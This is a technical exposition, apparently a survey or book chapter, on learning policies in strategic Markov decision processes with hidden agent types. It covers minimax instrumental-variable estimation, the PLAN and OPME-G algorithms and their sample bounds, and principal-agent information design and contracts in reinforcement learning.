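Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models*, describe this as a game in which a modeller picks R and an adversary looks for a function f that exposes an error in R. In the example, the least-squares line is 1.8o − 0.4. The reward it leaves unexplained averages 0.4 when x = 0 and −0.4 when x = 1. The adversary sets f to these values and scores 0.08, whereas the adversary can score no more than 0 against the true R.

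The adversary's set of functions 𝓕, or discriminator class, must be neither too small nor too large. If it contains only constants, the least-squares line passes the test because its errors average to zero. If it contains every function and each state-action pair occurs once, the adversary can set f equal to each individual value of r − R, which makes the score half the mean squared residual. The method then reduces to least squares. Dikkala and colleagues require 𝓕 to contain the average difference, given the instrument, between any two candidates for R. Under this condition, the error in m shrinks with a measure of how easily the function classes fit random noise. For linear functions with k parameters, the error is about √(k/T), apart from logarithmic factors.

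### Learning the transitions

The same confounding affects the next state s′, which depends on the type through both the signal and ψ(θ). When ψ(θ) is added to G(s, x, o) and has mean zero, the moment equation is E[s′ − G(s, x, o) | s, x] = 0, and there is one such equation for each coordinate of the state. Yu and colleagues use this version.

Hu and colleagues also treat transitions that do not have this additive form. The unknown is then a whole probability distribution P(s′ | s, x, o). They turn it into ordinary numbers by choosing a function g of the next state and requiring

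E[ g(s′) − (the average of g under P(· | s, x, o)) | s, x ] = 0.

The functions g are the optimal value functions of all the candidate models. When planning, the principal uses the transition probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, so she can ignore errors that leave this average unchanged. For example, if two conditions of the company are worth the same in every later year, she doesn't need to know which is more likely. The estimator's adversary now chooses both g and f. The principal therefore needs a class of functions g that contains the optimal value function of every model she considers possible.

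This equation is a stronger assumption than the additive version when the type also affects the next state directly. Suppose s′ = o + θ in the numerical example, with x = 0. The next state is 2 or −2, and its square averages 4. Now suppose P models the next state after a given signal as that signal plus the effect of a freshly drawn type. The next state would be 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, and its square would average 2. The mean is 0 in both cases, so the equation holds for s′ but fails for its square. Value functions are rarely linear, so the type's direct effect has to average out across the whole distribution of next states.

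### Ill-posedness

The minimax estimator makes m small, but the principal needs R to be accurate for each signal. Let ν be the difference between a candidate R and the true one. Hu and colleagues define the ill-posedness measure as

τ = max over ν of E[ν(s, x, o)²] / E[(E[ν(s, x, o) | s, x])²],

where the maximum also covers the principal's policies and the corresponding errors in the transitions. The numerator is the mean squared error she cares about, and the denominator is the part of it that the instrument reveals. τ is never below 1, and it is large when errors nearly cancel out for every state and action.

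A weak response to the principal's actions makes τ large. If the signal in the example is changed to o = κx + θ and R can be any straight line in o, the ratio is largest for an error whose average over the two actions is zero, and τ = 1 + 4/κ². So τ is 5 when κ = 1 and 401 when κ = 0.1. The standard error of the instrumental slope is about 2/(κ√T), so 10,000 records give an error of about 0.02 when κ = 1, but the same error takes a million records when κ = 0.1. Rarely varying the action has a similar effect.

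Recovering R also depends on which functions are allowed. The example has four possible signals but only two actions. If R could be any function of the signal, the principal would have four unknown values and two equations, R(−1) + R(1) = 0 and R(0) + R(2) = 2. R(o) = o solves them, but so does a function with R(1) = 5 and R(−1) = −5. Assuming that R is a straight line rules out such solutions.

A similar problem arises if R can depend directly on the action. For each action, the misleading regression 2o − x and the true R both average x, so the misleading regression also satisfies the moment equation and τ is infinite. The principal can separate the two effects if she knows the direct one, such as the cost of share options, or if agents respond more strongly in some states than in others. Yu and colleagues write R as a function of the state, action and signal, so they rule out this confusion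 by assuming that τ is finite.

With very flexible function classes, averaging over signals blurs the fine detail of R. Yu and colleagues use a result of Dikkala and colleagues to work out how much accuracy this loses. If the detail in R and the part of it that survives averaging fade at the same polynomial rate, an error of δ in m can mean an error of about √δ in R. When δ shrinks like 1/√T, the error in R shrinks only like T^(−1/4), and reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε⁴ records instead of 1/ε². If the surviving part fades exponentially instead, the error in R may shrink only like a power of 1/log(1/δ), which is far too slow to be useful.

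### Noise that averages zero in only one population

The moment equation requires φ(θ) to average zero for every state and action. Hu and colleagues point out that this does not restrict the model in the source population, because the principal can move any non-zero average into R. Suppose an able executive brings the shareholders a hidden benefit of 5 and a mediocre one brings none. If 80% of executives are able, the benefit averages 4. Adding 4 to R leaves φ at 1 for able executives and −4 for mediocre ones, the values used in the previous section.

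φ will average zero in another population only if the hidden benefit has the same average there. In the region where only 20% of executives are able, φ averages −3, but this does not change the best policy because it lowers the reward from every action equally.

This argument relies on the type being independent of the state and action. If able executives prefer healthy companies, the average hidden benefit depends on the company's condition. The principal could still include this average in R for the source population, but R would then reflect a recruitment pattern that may not exist in the target population.

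The argument also does not extend to transitions. Suppose the 5 and 0 are additions to next year's cash. The estimated G already includes the source average of 4, so the principal must subtract 3 for the target. To work this out, she needs the source average as well as the raw effects and the target population. Yu and colleagues assume that she knows ψ for the target but not the source distribution of types, so their planning formula is correct only if the ψ she knows is measured from the source average.

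### PLAN: learning from past records

Yu and colleagues combine the minimax estimator with pessimism in an algorithm called PLAN (pessimistic policy learning with algorithmic instruments). It works from T independent episodes produced by a policy that may have used earlier states, actions and signals.

1. For each step, compute the minimax loss of every candidate R and G.
2. Keep the candidates whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest. With high probability, the true functions are among them.
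3. Turn each remaining combination into an aggregated model for the target population, using the type distribution, signal rule and noise terms that the principal knows.
4. Find each policy's lowest value over these models, and choose the policy for which it is highest.

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy, Ĵ(π) its lowest value over the remaining models, π* the best policy and π̂ PLAN's choice. Then J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*). The first inequality holds because the true model is one of those that remain, and the second because PLAN picks the policy with the highest Ĵ. So

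J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

PLAN's loss depends only on how well the data describe the best policy. Suppose the best policy is worth 5.8 and its lowest estimate is 5. PLAN then loses at most 0.8, however little data there is on other policies. An optimistic method could choose a policy that nobody had tried, because the data would not rule out a very high value for it.

The records must therefore cover the best policy, but not every policy. Yu and colleagues measure coverage by a ratio C, which is a candidate's mean squared error under the best policy in the target population divided by its mean squared error in the records. C is at most the largest ratio of the probability of a state, action and signal under that policy in the target to their probability in the records. In the shareholders' one-year problem, the best plan for the target is a flat salary, under which results are poor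 with probability 0.66 in the target and 0.54 in the source. If half the records involve flat salaries, the largest ratio is 0.66/(0.5 × 0.54), or about 2.4. If one in a hundred does, it is about 122.

The principal needs records of the best action to evaluate it, and records of other actions or states to remove the bias. If every record involved a flat salary, coverage would be good, with a largest ratio of only about 1.2. But the pay plan would never vary, so τ would be infinite unless the company's condition changed the signals enough to act as an instrument.

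When R and G are linear, PLAN's loss is at most of order

H² √(Cτdk/T),

leaving out logarithmic factors and the bound on the size of the functions. Here d is the number of coordinates of the state and k is the larger of the numbers of features that describe the instrument and the inputs to R. The number of episodes for an accuracy of ε is therefore about H⁴Cτdk/ε². One factor of H comes from adding up the errors over the steps, and the other from the effect of a transition error on all later rewards. (Yu and colleagues write C and τ for the square roots of the ratios used here.)

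They describe the error at each step as the best possible apart from the ill-posedness factor. The 1/√T rate requires C and τ to stay bounded as T grows, and it depends on the function class. For neural networks that approximate functions of q inputs with smoothness α, the rate is T^(−α/(2α+q)), or T^(−1/4) when α = 2 and q = 4, multiplied by the ill-posedness factor. The theorem bounds the number of episodes but not the computing time, and the last step of PLAN searches over all policies and all remaining models at once.

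### Three special cases

Strategic regression is the case with a single step and linear functions. In Yu and colleagues' example, a school announces how much each subject will count in an exam. With d subjects, PLAN's loss is of order √(Cτd/T). The announced weights must vary in every relevant direction. If the school always raises the weights on mathematics and essays together, both marks may rise together, and the school cannot tell from its records which subject improves the overall result. Harris and colleagues estimate the coefficients for this problem, and PLAN adds a guarantee for the policy based on them.

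In a strategic bandit, the principal acts twice. For example, a firm sends out information about the stock market, traders respond, and the firm acts again after seeing their response. Its reward depends on that response and on its second action. Only the first action can serve as the instrument, because the second depends on the response, which already reflects the traders' types. The loss has the same form as before, but variation in the first action now has to identify how the reward depends on both the response and the second action.

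The third case is the shop from the previous section, where the recommendation is the instrument and customers may ignore it. Suppose the shop recommends a laptop to a random half of its customers. This raises the share who buy one from 20% to 50% and average revenue by $240, so each extra laptop brings in 240/0.3 = $800. Comparing buyers with other customers would also count the accessories that keen buyers tend to add. The calculation assumes that a laptop sale is worth the same whoever buys it, as in the strategic MDP, where the type adds to the reward but does not change R. Suppose instead that customers persuaded by the recommendation bring in $800 and those who would have bought anyway bring in $1,000. The estimate is still $800, which would be too low for a population with more of the second group.

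## Exploring online and the number of samples needed

PLAN cannot fill gaps in the records it starts from, but a principal who interacts with agents herself can. Hu and colleagues give an algorithm for this called OPME-G (optimistic planning with minimax estimation, general version). The difficulty is that she chooses each policy based on earlier results, so her records are no longer independent of one another.

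### Data that depend on earlier results

Suppose the principal tries a policy that succeeds half the time. She drops it if the first try fails and tries it once more if the first try succeeds. Her recorded success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. It averages 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. The error bounds that Yu and colleagues use for PLAN assume independent episodes, so they do not cover data gathered this way.

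The remedy is to add up surprises, where a surprise is the difference between an episode's outcome and its expected value given everything before it. In the example, the surprises add up to −1/2 if the first try fails, 0 after a success and then a failure, and 1 after two successes, so the expected value of their sum is zero. It is zero however the principal uses past results, because she chooses each policy before its episode begins. Such a sequence of surprises is called a martingale difference sequence.

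Freedman's inequality limits the sum of the surprises X₁, X₂ and so on. If none is larger than M in size, then for any fixed λ between 0 and 1/M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

X₁ + … + X_T ≤ 0.72λV + log(1/δ)/λ,

where V is the sum of their variances, each computed given the past. For 10,000 surprises of ±1/2, V is 2,500. With δ = 0.01 and the best choice of λ, the sum is at most about 182, or 0.018 per episode.

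Because the limit depends on the variance, the principal learns faster than a cruder argument would suggest. In the minimax loss, the adversary's function f multiplies each surprise, so the variance shrinks with f², and the penalty ½f² outweighs most of the noise. Hu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the total loss of the true R never exceeds

β₁ = 28B² log(TH|𝓕||𝓡|/δ).

Here B bounds the size of the functions, |𝓕| is the number of functions in the adversary's class, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. The number of episodes T appears only inside the logarithm. An inequality that used only the largest possible surprise would allow noise of order √T, and the final sample count would grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

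The proof has a small gap here. Hu and colleagues set λ according to the total variance, which depends on policies the principal has not yet chosen. Applying the inequality to a short list of fixed λ values closes the gap and adds only a logarithmic factor.

### OPME-G line by line

The principal starts with a class 𝓡 of candidate reward functions, a class 𝓟 of candidate transition probabilities, the adversary's class 𝓕 and a class 𝓖 of value functions. Under her first policy, every action is equally likely. Each episode then runs as follows.

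1. She follows the current policy for H steps in the source population, and records the state, action, signal, reward and next state at each step.
2. For each step, she computes the risk of every candidate R. This is its minimax loss from the previous section, added up over all episodes so far.
3. She computes the risk of every candidate P in the same way, except that the adversary also chooses a value function g from 𝓖.
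4. She keeps each R whose risk is at most β₁ and each P whose risk is at most β₂, which has |𝓖||𝓟| in place of |𝓡|.
5. She turns every remaining combination of R and P into an aggregated model of the target population, using the target's type distribution and signal rule, which she must already know.
6. She finds the best policy in each of these models, picks the model in which that policy has the highest value, and uses the policy in the next episode.

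After T episodes, she picks one of her T policies at random as the answer.

PLAN keeps a candidate if its loss is close to the lowest loss. OPME-G instead compares the loss with a fixed threshold. This lets Hu and colleagues drop the assumption, which Yu and colleagues needed, that whenever 𝓕 contains f, it also contains −f and every scaled-down copy of f.

Ruling out a wrong candidate can take many episodes. If B = 1 and the logarithm is 20, the threshold is 560. A candidate R that leaves 0.1 of the reward unexplained on average, in every state and after every action, adds about ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 to its risk per episode, so ruling it out takes about 112,000 episodes. If it leaves 0.2 unexplained, ruling it out takes about 28,000.

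### Estimating on the source, exploring for the target

The principal estimates R and P from the source population but chooses what to try next based on what would be best in the target population. Hu and colleagues reject a standard method of adapting the data, giving more weight to records typical of the target, because the principal does not know the source distribution of types. Even correct weights would not remove the confounding.

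In the shareholders' one-year problem, suppose they know everything except the value v of good results, which is really 10. In the target population, share options cost 2 and raise the chance of good results from 0.34 to 0.42, so they are worthwhile only if v is above 25. At first the shareholders consider any v up to 40 possible. At v = 40, options would bring 14.8 after their cost and a flat salary would bring 13.6, so they try options. Once the data rule out values above 25, they switch to a flat salary and stay with it. They never need to find out whether v is 10 or 15, because both values lead to the same plan.

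Shareholders exploring for the source population would instead settle on options, because options raise the chance of good results there from 0.46 to 0.78 and are worthwhile whenever v is above 6.25.

Hu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T, but this regret measures what each policy would have lost in the target population. During the experiment, the shareholders earn their money from the source population, where a flat salary brings them 1.2 a year less than options would. The sample count is therefore more useful, since it gives the time needed before the policy is ready for the target.

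### The sample bound

Hu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the candidate classes contain the true functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes OPME-G needs to find a policy within ε of the best in the target population is at most

Õ( Σₕ B² Dₕ τₕ Cₕ log(|𝓡 × 𝓟 × 𝓖 × 𝓕|/δ) / ε² ),

where the sum runs over the H steps. Dₕ is the Eluder dimension, which measures how many different policies she may have to try. τₕ is the ill-posedness measure from the previous section, and Cₕ is the transfer factor, which measures how much errors grow between the two populations.

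The proof shows where the factors come from. The true model survives with high probability, so the principal's loss in an episode is at most the amount by which she overestimates her policy's value, by the usual optimism argument. That overestimate is at most the sum of her errors in R and P over the steps. The thresholds limit the total squared error on past episodes, averaged over signals, to a multiple of B² times the logarithm. Multiplying by τₕ gives a limit for individual signals in the source, and multiplying by Cₕ gives one for the target. Dₕ limits how often a model that fits all past policies can be wrong about the next one.

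For example, let H = 5, B = 1, D = 10, τ = 5, C = 2, the logarithm 20 and ε = 0.1. The theorem leaves out a constant and some logarithms, so only the ratios between these counts are meaningful:

| Case | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 million |
| ε halved to 0.05 | 4 million |
| C tripled to 6 | 3 million |
| Both changes | 12 million |
| Twice as many candidate models | 1.03 million |

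The principal can therefore afford a generous list of candidates, but she pays heavily for accuracy.

The dependence on H is worse than in the stated formula. The regret bound behind the theorem sums square roots over the steps, and squaring that sum can give up to H times the stated count. B must also bound the value functions, which can be as large as H when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the other factors are the same at every step, the proof supports a count of order H⁴/ε², the same dependence on H and ε as for PLAN.

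### Eluder dimension and the linear case

The Eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of policies in which, for every policy, some candidate model is nearly right about the average results of all the earlier policies but clearly wrong about that one. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, define this version and compare it with the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest list of vectors in which none is a combination of earlier ones.

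In the linear case, R is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, action and signal. An error in the weights then affects a policy's expected reward only through the policy's average features, which are k numbers. After k policies with independent average features, every other policy's averages are a combination of those she has seen. The Eluder dimension is therefore about k, apart from logarithms, and the same holds for transition probabilities that are linear in the features. The bound becomes

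Õ( Σₕ B² k τₕ Cₕ log(|𝓡 × 𝓟 × 𝓖 × 𝓕|/δ) / ε² ).

There are infinitely many possible weights, so the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class replaces the size of the class. For k weights, the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to k. The number of episodes needed then grows as k², so doubling the number of features requires about four times as many. Hidden types don't cause this growth, since Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi report that the best possible regret in one standard linear setting without agents is of order k√T, which also converts to k²/ε² episodes.

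If no structure links the actions, the principal learns nothing about one action from the results of another, and the Eluder dimension can be as large as the number of separate cases. Hu and colleagues list generalised linear functions, which apply a fixed curve to a weighted sum, among the classes with a small dimension. But *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves a lower bound on a related version of the dimension for these functions, so a principal who uses one should check the dimension for her curve and range of weights.

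### The transfer factor

For a candidate with error ν, the transfer factor compares the mean squared error in the two populations under the same policy:

Cₕ = max over ν and policies of E_target[ν(s, x, o)²] / E_source[ν(s, x, o)²].

PLAN's coverage ratio also includes the difference between the policy that produced the records and the best policy. A principal using OPME-G runs the policies she is evaluating, so Cₕ includes only the difference between the populations. However, Cₕ is the worst case over all policies, while PLAN's ratio involves only the best one.

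Cₕ is at most the largest ratio of target to source probabilities. In the one-year problem, poor results under options have probability 0.58 in the target and 0.22 in the source, a ratio of 2.64. Cₕ can be much smaller if the principal already knows a lot about R. If v is the only unknown, she can be wrong only about good results, which are rarer in the target, so Cₕ is 0.34/0.46, or 0.74.

C can also grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the state records all past results, and a policy uses options every year. Five poor years in a row are 2.64⁵, or about 127, times as likely in the target as in the source. If the candidates can differ in that case alone, C₅ reaches 127.

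Hu and colleagues suggest an application in which the factor could be large. An experimenter tests a mechanism on language models at almost no cost, then adapts the results to people. If people often respond in ways that the models rarely do, she will need many more trials to learn the value of those responses.

### Does exploration keep the instrument varying?

The bound is useful only if τₕ is finite, and τₕ is defined over every policy the principal might use. After the first episode, OPME-G uses only policies that are optimal in some MDP, and such a policy may always take the same action in a given state. If it does, neither the state nor the action in the instrument varies at the first step, because the initial state is fixed.

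Even in simple cases, τ can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no finite bound. In the earlier example with signal o = x + θ, a principal who always chooses x = 1 sees signals of 0 and 2 equally often. A candidate R that is too low by 1 at signal 0 and too high by 1 at signal 2 fits her average reward perfectly, so τ is infinite. The theorem gives a finite bound only if the class 𝓡 excludes such errors, as it does when v is the only unknown.

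A simple repair would be to choose actions at random in every second episode. That would roughly double the number of episodes but keep the actions varying. Hu and colleagues do not include this step.

### What the lower bound proves

Hu and colleagues call their bound tight because of a result on ordinary MDPs by Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. For any algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, they construct an MDP with S states and A actions in which it needs, on average, at least

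H³SA log(1/δ) / (3456ε²)

episodes. The result requires H to be at least 4, δ at most 1/16 and ε at most H/24, along with mild conditions on S and A. With H = 10, S = 6, A = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 1,040 episodes.

In their construction, the learner begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave, where to go and which action to take there. There are about HSA combinations of these choices, and only one raises the chance of reaching a rewarding state slightly above 1/2. That state gives a total reward of about H, so increasing the value by ε requires raising the probability by only about ε/H. Detecting a difference this small takes about H²/ε² tries for each combination.

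An ordinary MDP is a strategic MDP in which the agent's type has no effect, so the lower bound also applies to Hu and colleagues' problem, and no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² in general. The lower bound does not show that the dependence on τ, C, D or B is the best possible, because its construction contains no confounding and no second population. Hu and colleagues leave that question to future work.

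They argue in an appendix that the ill-posedness and transfer factors are necessary. For ill-posedness, they cite known limits on instrumental-variable estimation. Averaging over signals hides some patterns of error in R more than others. If averaging shrinks the j-th pattern by a factor of about j^(−α), the mean squared error from n samples falls no faster than n^(−b/(b+α)), where b reflects how smooth R is. This rate is 1/n when α = 0 and 1/√n when α = b, and when α is very large the error hardly falls at all.

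This limit applies to estimating R, which the principal does not always need. If the source and target populations are the same, she can use ordinary Q-learning, whose bound contains no τ. She therefore has to deal with ill-posedness only when transferring knowledge between different populations, but OPME-G is subject to it even when the populations are the same.

For the transfer factor, they cite work on learning across populations, which requires that nothing common in the target be extremely rare in the source. If some signal occurs only in the target, the source data contain no direct evidence of its value. This is a worst case, since a principal who knows that R is a straight line can extrapolate. Neither argument shows that the factors must multiply, as they do in the theorem.

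### Computation and the choice of candidates

The theorem concerns the number of episodes, and Hu and colleagues do not analyse computing time. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates for R and 1,000 for P at each of five steps. That makes 10³⁰ combinations. The natural logarithm of this number is only 69, so the effect on the sample count is modest, but checking the combinations one by one is impossible. The principal also cannot choose the most favourable R separately in each state as she works backwards, because the same R must apply to every state at a given step. Computationally efficient methods usually need more structure, even without hidden types. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), for example, deals with deterministic transitions and policies whose values are linear in known features.

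Realizability, the assumption that the classes contain the right functions, is also demanding. 𝓡 and 𝓟 must contain the true reward and transition functions, and 𝓖 and 𝓕 must be as rich as the minimax estimator requires. What 𝓕 must contain depends on how signals arise in the source, which the principal does not know, so she has to choose a broad 𝓕 to be safe. If the true R is missing from 𝓡, the theorem gives no guarantee, and she may eventually reject every candidate or keep only models that underestimate the best policy.

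### Partial observation and later work

Hu and colleagues leave open what happens when the principal sees only part of the state. They give the example of a government or market with features that neither she nor the agents can observe. The martingale argument would still apply, but the instrument might be invalid. If a hidden market condition persists, it affects both the state she sees today and the reward she receives, so the observed state is no longer independent of the unexplained part of the reward.

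They ask whether bridge functions could help. A bridge function uses observed stand-ins for a hidden variable to reproduce its average effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses them to learn a policy from n independent past trajectories, with a loss that falls like 1/√n. An online version would also have to handle adaptively collected data.

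The closest later work on transfer, Liao, Ren and Yang's *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), also uses past records. It combines several source datasets when no single one is enough to work out what would happen in the target. It allows hidden factors to influence the recorded actions too, as when a driver brakes because of road conditions that nobody wrote down, whereas in a strategic MDP the principal's action is independent of the agent's type. The method chooses policies pessimistically, as PLAN does, and for linear one-step problems its loss also falls like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. It does not cover how a principal should choose which policy to try next.

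## When one agent acts through the whole decision process

In a strategic MDP, a new myopic agent arrives at each step. If one agent instead stays for the whole episode and plans ahead, the principal can influence what he does now by promising him something later. For example, a chief executive may accept a low salary this year in return for a bonus in three years. The principal can earn more this way, but her best policy at each step then depends on what she promised earlier.

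### Private observations on both sides

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues give a general model of this situation. The principal and the agent both have private information and care about their total reward over the H steps. The principal commits to a policy before the episode begins. Each step runs as follows.

1. Chance draws a state s, which neither party sees, and a private observation for each of them. The agent's observation θ serves as his type for this step, and ω denotes the principal's.
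2. The agent reports an observation θ′, which may be false.
3. The principal uses ω, θ′ and the history so far to choose her own action and to recommend one to the agent.
4. Both act at the same time, and the agent may ignore the recommendation.
5. Each receives a reward that depends on the state and both actions. The state and actions also determine the odds of the next state and observations.

The problem is mechanism design repeated over time if only the agent observes and only the principal acts, and information design if only the principal observes and only the agent acts.

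The model also includes the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker sees only clues about the state. Her best action can depend on every clue so far, and with two possible clues per step, there are over a billion possible sequences after 30 steps. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

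The problem remains hard even if the principal observes everything, as long as the agent does not. Gan and colleagues consider a case where the principal gains exactly what the agent loses. She can do no better than stay silent, because he would ignore any signal that hurt him. Her payoff is then the negative of the most he can earn on his own, so computing it requires solving his POMDP.

This is why, at the end of each step, they let both parties learn everything that happened in it, a condition known as hindsight observability. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea for a single learner that sees the hidden states afterwards during training, and proved that it can learn efficiently even in POMDPs where learning would otherwise take too many samples. With two parties, both need this information. Once they know the last state and actions, nothing earlier helps either of them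 predict the next step.

The assumption fits repeated games and problems where both parties can see the state, but it fits poorly when the agent's private information never changes. Under this assumption, an employee with fixed ability would have nothing left to hide after the first step.

### Inducible value sets

In an ordinary MDP, the backward calculation needs only one number for each state. Here the principal must track the agent's future reward as well as her own, because his future reward determines what he will do now. Gan and colleagues use pairs (v_P, v_A), where v_P is her expected total from a given step onwards and v_A is his. The inducible value set contains every pair she can achieve with some policy when he responds in his own best interest. This set depends only on the step and on the last state and actions, since whatever she can do after one history she can also do after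 another that ended the same way.

A pair v belongs to the set at step h if the principal can find a policy for that step, and an onward pair v′ for everything that might happen in it, such that:

- v is the average of the current rewards plus v′ when the agent is honest and obedient;
- he cannot expect a larger total by misreporting, disobeying or both;
- every v′ belongs to the inducible value set of the next step.

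In a two-step example, week 1 is the tutor's earlier problem, where a hard sheet is worth 1 to her and an easy one is worth 1 to the pupil. In week 2 she chooses between a game, worth 1 to the pupil and nothing to her, and a drill, worth 0.4 to her and nothing to him. If she chooses the game with probability q, the pair for week 2 is (0.4(1 − q), q). The set for week 2 is therefore the line segment from (0.4, 0) to (0, 1).

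In week 1, let m be the probability that she sets the sheet that is hard for the type he reports. She learns his true type at the end of the week, so week 2 can depend on whether he lied. She gives him the drill if he lied, and the game with probability q if he was honest. Over the two weeks he gets 1 − m + q if he is honest and m if he lies, so he is honest if q ≥ 2m − 1. Her own total is m + 0.4(1 − q). At q = 2m − 1 this equals 0.8 + 0.2m, which is largest when m = 1. She should therefore always set the hard sheet and always reward honesty with the game, which gives her a total of 1.

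If week 2 could not depend on week 1, she would earn at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The same limit would apply if she never learned his type, because a liar and an honest pupil who made the same report would then be treated the same in week 2.

The full set for week 1 is a quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (0.9, 0.5), (0.4, 1) and (0, 2). A tutor who starts in week 1 picks (1, 1). If there were an earlier week, she might promise (0, 2) as a reward for that week or threaten (0.9, 0.5) as a punishment, so she would need the whole set, not just its best point.

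In larger problems the sets can have too many corners to compute exactly, so Gan and colleagues approximate each one by a polygon. They slice the set at values of v_P spaced ε/H apart and use linear programming to find the lowest and highest v_A on each slice. The polygon is the convex hull of these points and the points where v_A is smallest and largest overall. The principal can lose up to ε/H per step, and at most ε in total, but the agent's values stay exact. Since his incentives depend only on those values, honesty remains exactly optimal for him. The computing time is polynomial in H, 1/ε and the numbers of states, actions and observations.

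A table of what to do after every history would still be exponentially long, so the principal computes her policy as the episode unfolds. She starts with the best pair in the first set. At each step, she solves for that step and carries forward the pair for the next step that matches what happened.

### Learning when both players' regret counts

Now suppose neither party knows the transition probabilities. Gan and colleagues measure the principal's regret over T episodes in the usual way. They also define a regret for the agent, which is how much he loses by being honest and obedient instead of best responding to each policy the principal announces.

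The algorithm begins with reward-free exploration, learning the transition probabilities well enough to evaluate any policy under any reward function. This suits a problem with two reward functions and many possible lies. About ζ/δ² episodes are enough to estimate the value of every policy, and of every deviation from it, to within δ/2. Here ζ = H⁵S²A³O², where S, A and O are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations.

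The principal accepts any policy under which the agent could gain at most δ by deviating in the estimated model. If she required exact incentive compatibility there, a tiny error in the model could exclude the truly best policy, because honesty may be only just optimal under it. For any truly incentive-compatible policy, the estimated model understates the agent's payoff from honesty by at most δ/2 and overstates the payoff from a lie by at most δ/2, so the policy passes the relaxed test.

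She uses the best policy that passes for the rest of the time, and each player then loses at most 2δ per episode. The total regret of each is of order

ζ/δ² + δT,

and δ = (ζ/T)^(1/3) balances the two terms, which gives Õ(ζ^(1/3)T^(2/3)). The proof charges at most 1 for each exploration episode, although the rewards in an episode can add up to H, so the dependence on H should be slightly worse. The constant is also large. With five steps, five states, four joint actions and four joint observations, ζ is 80 million, and the bound says little until T is well above that.

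The result also requires the agent to follow the protocol during learning and forgo gains as small as δ afterwards. Gan and colleagues argue that he does not know the probabilities either, so he cannot work out how best to deviate. This argument is less convincing for an expert agent, such as a chief executive who knows the business better than the shareholders do.

The matching lower bound comes from Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*. Their principal sees random events as they happen and recommends actions to an agent who faces a tree of decisions. At the start, she does not know the probabilities of the events. They prove that no algorithm can make obedience optimal for the agent in every round with high probability, so they also allow him some regret.

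If the principal learns the outcome of every event, including those on branches the agent did not take, both regrets are of order √T. If she sees only the branch he took, she faces a trade-off between the two. Her own reward depends on the branches that obedient agents reach, and she learns about those as she goes. The agent's incentives also depend on the branches he would reach by disobeying. She doesn't see those when he obeys, so she has to explore them on purpose.

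Suppose she explores for N episodes, where N is at least √T. This costs her about N. Her estimates of his incentives are then off by about 1/√N, so obedience may cost him that much in each later episode, or T/√N in all. Over a million episodes the approximate regrets are:

| Exploration episodes | Principal's regret | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (T^(1/2)) | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 (T^(2/3)) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

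Bernasconi and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially the best possible for N between T^(1/2) and T^(2/3). The principal's regret can be T^(1/2), but only if the agent's regret rises to T^(3/4). The lower bound of T^(2/3) applies to the larger of the two regrets.

### Contracts within an MDP

Three papers put contracts into an MDP with a far-sighted agent. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) study how a principal learns which payments to offer. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) look for an equilibrium between the principal's payments and the agent's actions. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) compute the best payments for a principal who already knows the whole model.

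| Work | What the principal sees | What is hidden | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | States, rewards and, after paying, the agent's action | The action at the time of payment; at first, the transition probabilities | Õ(√T) regret if she knows the agent's costs |
| Ivanov and colleagues | States and outcomes | The action | Equilibrium after at most H + 1 rounds of optimisation; no regret bound |
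| Bollini and colleagues | States and her rewards | The action | A near-optimal policy in polynomial time; no learning |

The papers also differ in what the principal can credibly promise. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two steps. At each step the agent can work, which costs him 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, or idle, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. In a single step, a bonus b for success makes him work if 0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b, so she pays b = 1. She keeps 0.5 on average and he gets 0.1. If she paid nothing, he would idle and she would earn about 0.16 on average.

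Offering this contract at both steps brings her 1.0. She can do better by threatening to offer no bonus at step 2 if step 1 fails. Success at step 1 then gives him a future payoff worth 0.1 on top of the bonus, so a bonus of 0.9 is enough. She saves 0.09 in payments on average and loses about 0.03, because step 1 sometimes fails even when he works. Her total rises to about 1.056.

After a failure, however, she would rather pay the bonus and earn 0.5 than carry out the threat and earn 0.16. Ivanov and colleagues exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's policy is best from every state onwards. Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how he responds. Each round settles at least one more step, working backwards from the final step.

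They also ran the method with learned estimates instead of exact solutions. On randomly generated decision trees, the principal's reward came within 1–2% of the optimum, even though she chose the right action to induce in only about 90% of states. Small extra payments, which they call nudging, can guard against errors that would change the agent's response.

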